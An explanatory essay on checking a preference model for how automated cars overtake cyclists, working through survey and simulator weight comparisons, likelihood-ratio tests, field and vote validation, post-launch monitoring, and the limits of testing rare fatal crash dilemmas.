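Suppose a company wants to decide how its automated car should overtake cyclists. Its model has five weights, for the room the car leaves the cyclist, whether it crosses a solid centre line, delays to its passengers, delays to the traffic behind, and hard braking. The company fixes the pass marks before it sees any results.

The company first gives 400 people a written survey of 60 scenes. It fits the model to 320 people's answers to 48 scenes, then uses it to predict the other 80 people's answers to the remaining 12. The model gets 72% right, compared with 64% for the best single rule (always leave the cyclist more room). People repeat their own answers 82% of the time, so a model of each individual could get at most 90% right. A model with one set of weights for everyone could get at most 76%, because only 76% of answers match the most popular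 answer to each scene. The model therefore achieves 8 of the 12 possible percentage points of improvement over the rule. The company had required half, so the model passes.

Next, the company randomly assigns 240 new people to the written survey or a driving simulator and fits the model to each group's choices.

| Feature of the car's action | Weight in the survey | Weight in the simulator | Simulator weight ÷ survey weight |
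|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm less room for the cyclist | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0.58 |
| Crosses a solid line | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| 10 seconds' delay for passengers | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds' delay for traffic behind | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.50 |
| Brakes hard | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.38 |

Most of the simulator weights are about half as large, as one would expect if people chose less consistently. The exception is the weight for crossing a solid line, which is only an eighth as large. The log-likelihoods are −1,320 for the survey, −745 for the simulator and −2,083 for the joint model:

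LR = −2 × (−2,083 − (−1,320 − 745)) = 36

This is far above 9.49, so the model fails. When the company lets the weight for the solid line differ between the settings but keeps the other four shared, LR falls to 3. Four shared weights leave three degrees of freedom, and 3 is below the limit of 7.81 for that number. The failure therefore seems to concern only the solid line.

Using the simulator weights instead of the survey weights would change what the car does. For example, the car might have to choose between waiting behind a cyclist for 20 seconds and crossing the line to pass with plenty of room. With the survey weights, waiting scores −1.2 (−0.8 for the passengers and −0.4 for the traffic behind) and crossing scores −1.6, so the car waits. With the simulator weights, waiting scores −0.6 and crossing scores −0.2, so it crosses. If people had only been less consistent in the simulator,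 crossing would have scored −0.8 against −0.6 for waiting, and the car would still have waited.

The company shouldn't simply switch to the simulator weights, because the failure has at least three possible explanations. Drivers may not have noticed the line, in which case their choices aren't evidence of how much they care about it. They may have seen that the road ahead was clear, which the written scenes didn't mention. Or they may have ignored the line because nobody can get a fine or have a real crash in a simulator.

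Eye tracking shows that nearly all the drivers looked at the line. The company then adds a sentence to the written scenes saying that the road is visibly clear for 200 metres, and the survey weight for crossing changes from −1.6 to −0.5. At half the scale that would be −0.25, close to the −0.2 from the simulator. People care whether the road is visibly clear, and the original survey had left this out, so the company gives the model separate weights for crossing with a clear view and without one. It then tests the new version on new participants, because it used the earlier ones to find the fault.

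Cameras at 30 road sites record how drivers overtake. In the survey model, leaving 50 cm less room is as bad as making everybody wait 20 seconds (1.2 for the lost room, 0.6 for every 10 seconds of waiting). The recorded drivers behave as if it were only as bad as an 8-second wait. Impatience, misjudged distances or oncoming traffic that the cameras missed could explain the difference. The model is meant to represent what people want from an automated car, so drivers' habits alone are not a reason to change it.

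The company therefore looks for a real decision about the cars themselves. A town lets its residents vote between two settings for automated shuttles, one of which leaves cyclists 50 cm more room but adds 2 seconds to the average journey. The model scores the extra room at 1.2 and the delay at −0.12, a net score of 1.08, and so predicts that 75% will vote for more room. In the vote, 71% do. This supports the survey's trade-off between room and delay, at least in that town, but does not test the weights for braking or solid lines, because the two settings treated those the same way.

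Every month after launch, the company shows recorded overtakes to a random sample of residents, including cyclists. It has agreed with the town to review the weights if more than 30% of people reject the car's decisions. In the first summer, 22% do. None of the earlier tests included rain, and in winter the figure reaches 34%, mainly because people want the car to leave more room when it overtakes on wet roads.

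### Crashes that almost never happen

These tests are possible because cars frequently overtake cyclists. Routine decisions like this are much easier to check than rare, high-stakes dilemmas. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that ethical models often focus on such dilemmas, while routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist remain underexplored.

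Suppose a car has to choose between two victims once every 100 million kilometres, and a company's cars drive 20 million kilometres a year in total. The company would see one such case every five years, or about 20 in a century, which is too few to estimate a dozen weights.

Evidence about everyday driving can't simply fill this gap, because people may weigh things differently when lives are at stake. Researchers could raise the severity in steps, from a fright to a bruise to a broken arm, and check whether the ratios between the other weights stay the same. If the ratios already change between a fright and a bruise, there is no reason to trust a projection from minor injuries to deaths. If they stay the same at every step, the projection is more plausible, though the ratios could still change when lives are at stake.

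Ethics also limits how realistic these tests can be. On a test track, researchers can have a real car brake for a foam dummy, which shows how people react physically to a hazard. But participants who know it is a dummy aren't deciding whether to hurt somebody, and deceiving them could cause lasting distress. For fatal outcomes, the best evidence will probably remain considered judgments, including judgments of real crashes, rather than choices by people who believe somebody will die.

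Researchers can test, without harming anyone, how the critical model sorts outcomes into the low-harm and high-harm groups. Gros and colleagues recognise that a real car would have to do this within moments, using predictions and thresholds. Every injury in the survey was certain, but a car on the road might have to choose between definitely bruising somebody and taking a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. If any chance of death puts an outcome in the high-harm group, the car will always cause the bruise, even if the risk of death is one in a billion. If the function uses a threshold instead, somebody has to set it. Researchers could run the function on recordings of ordinary traffic, vary the threshold and ask people to judge the decisions that change.
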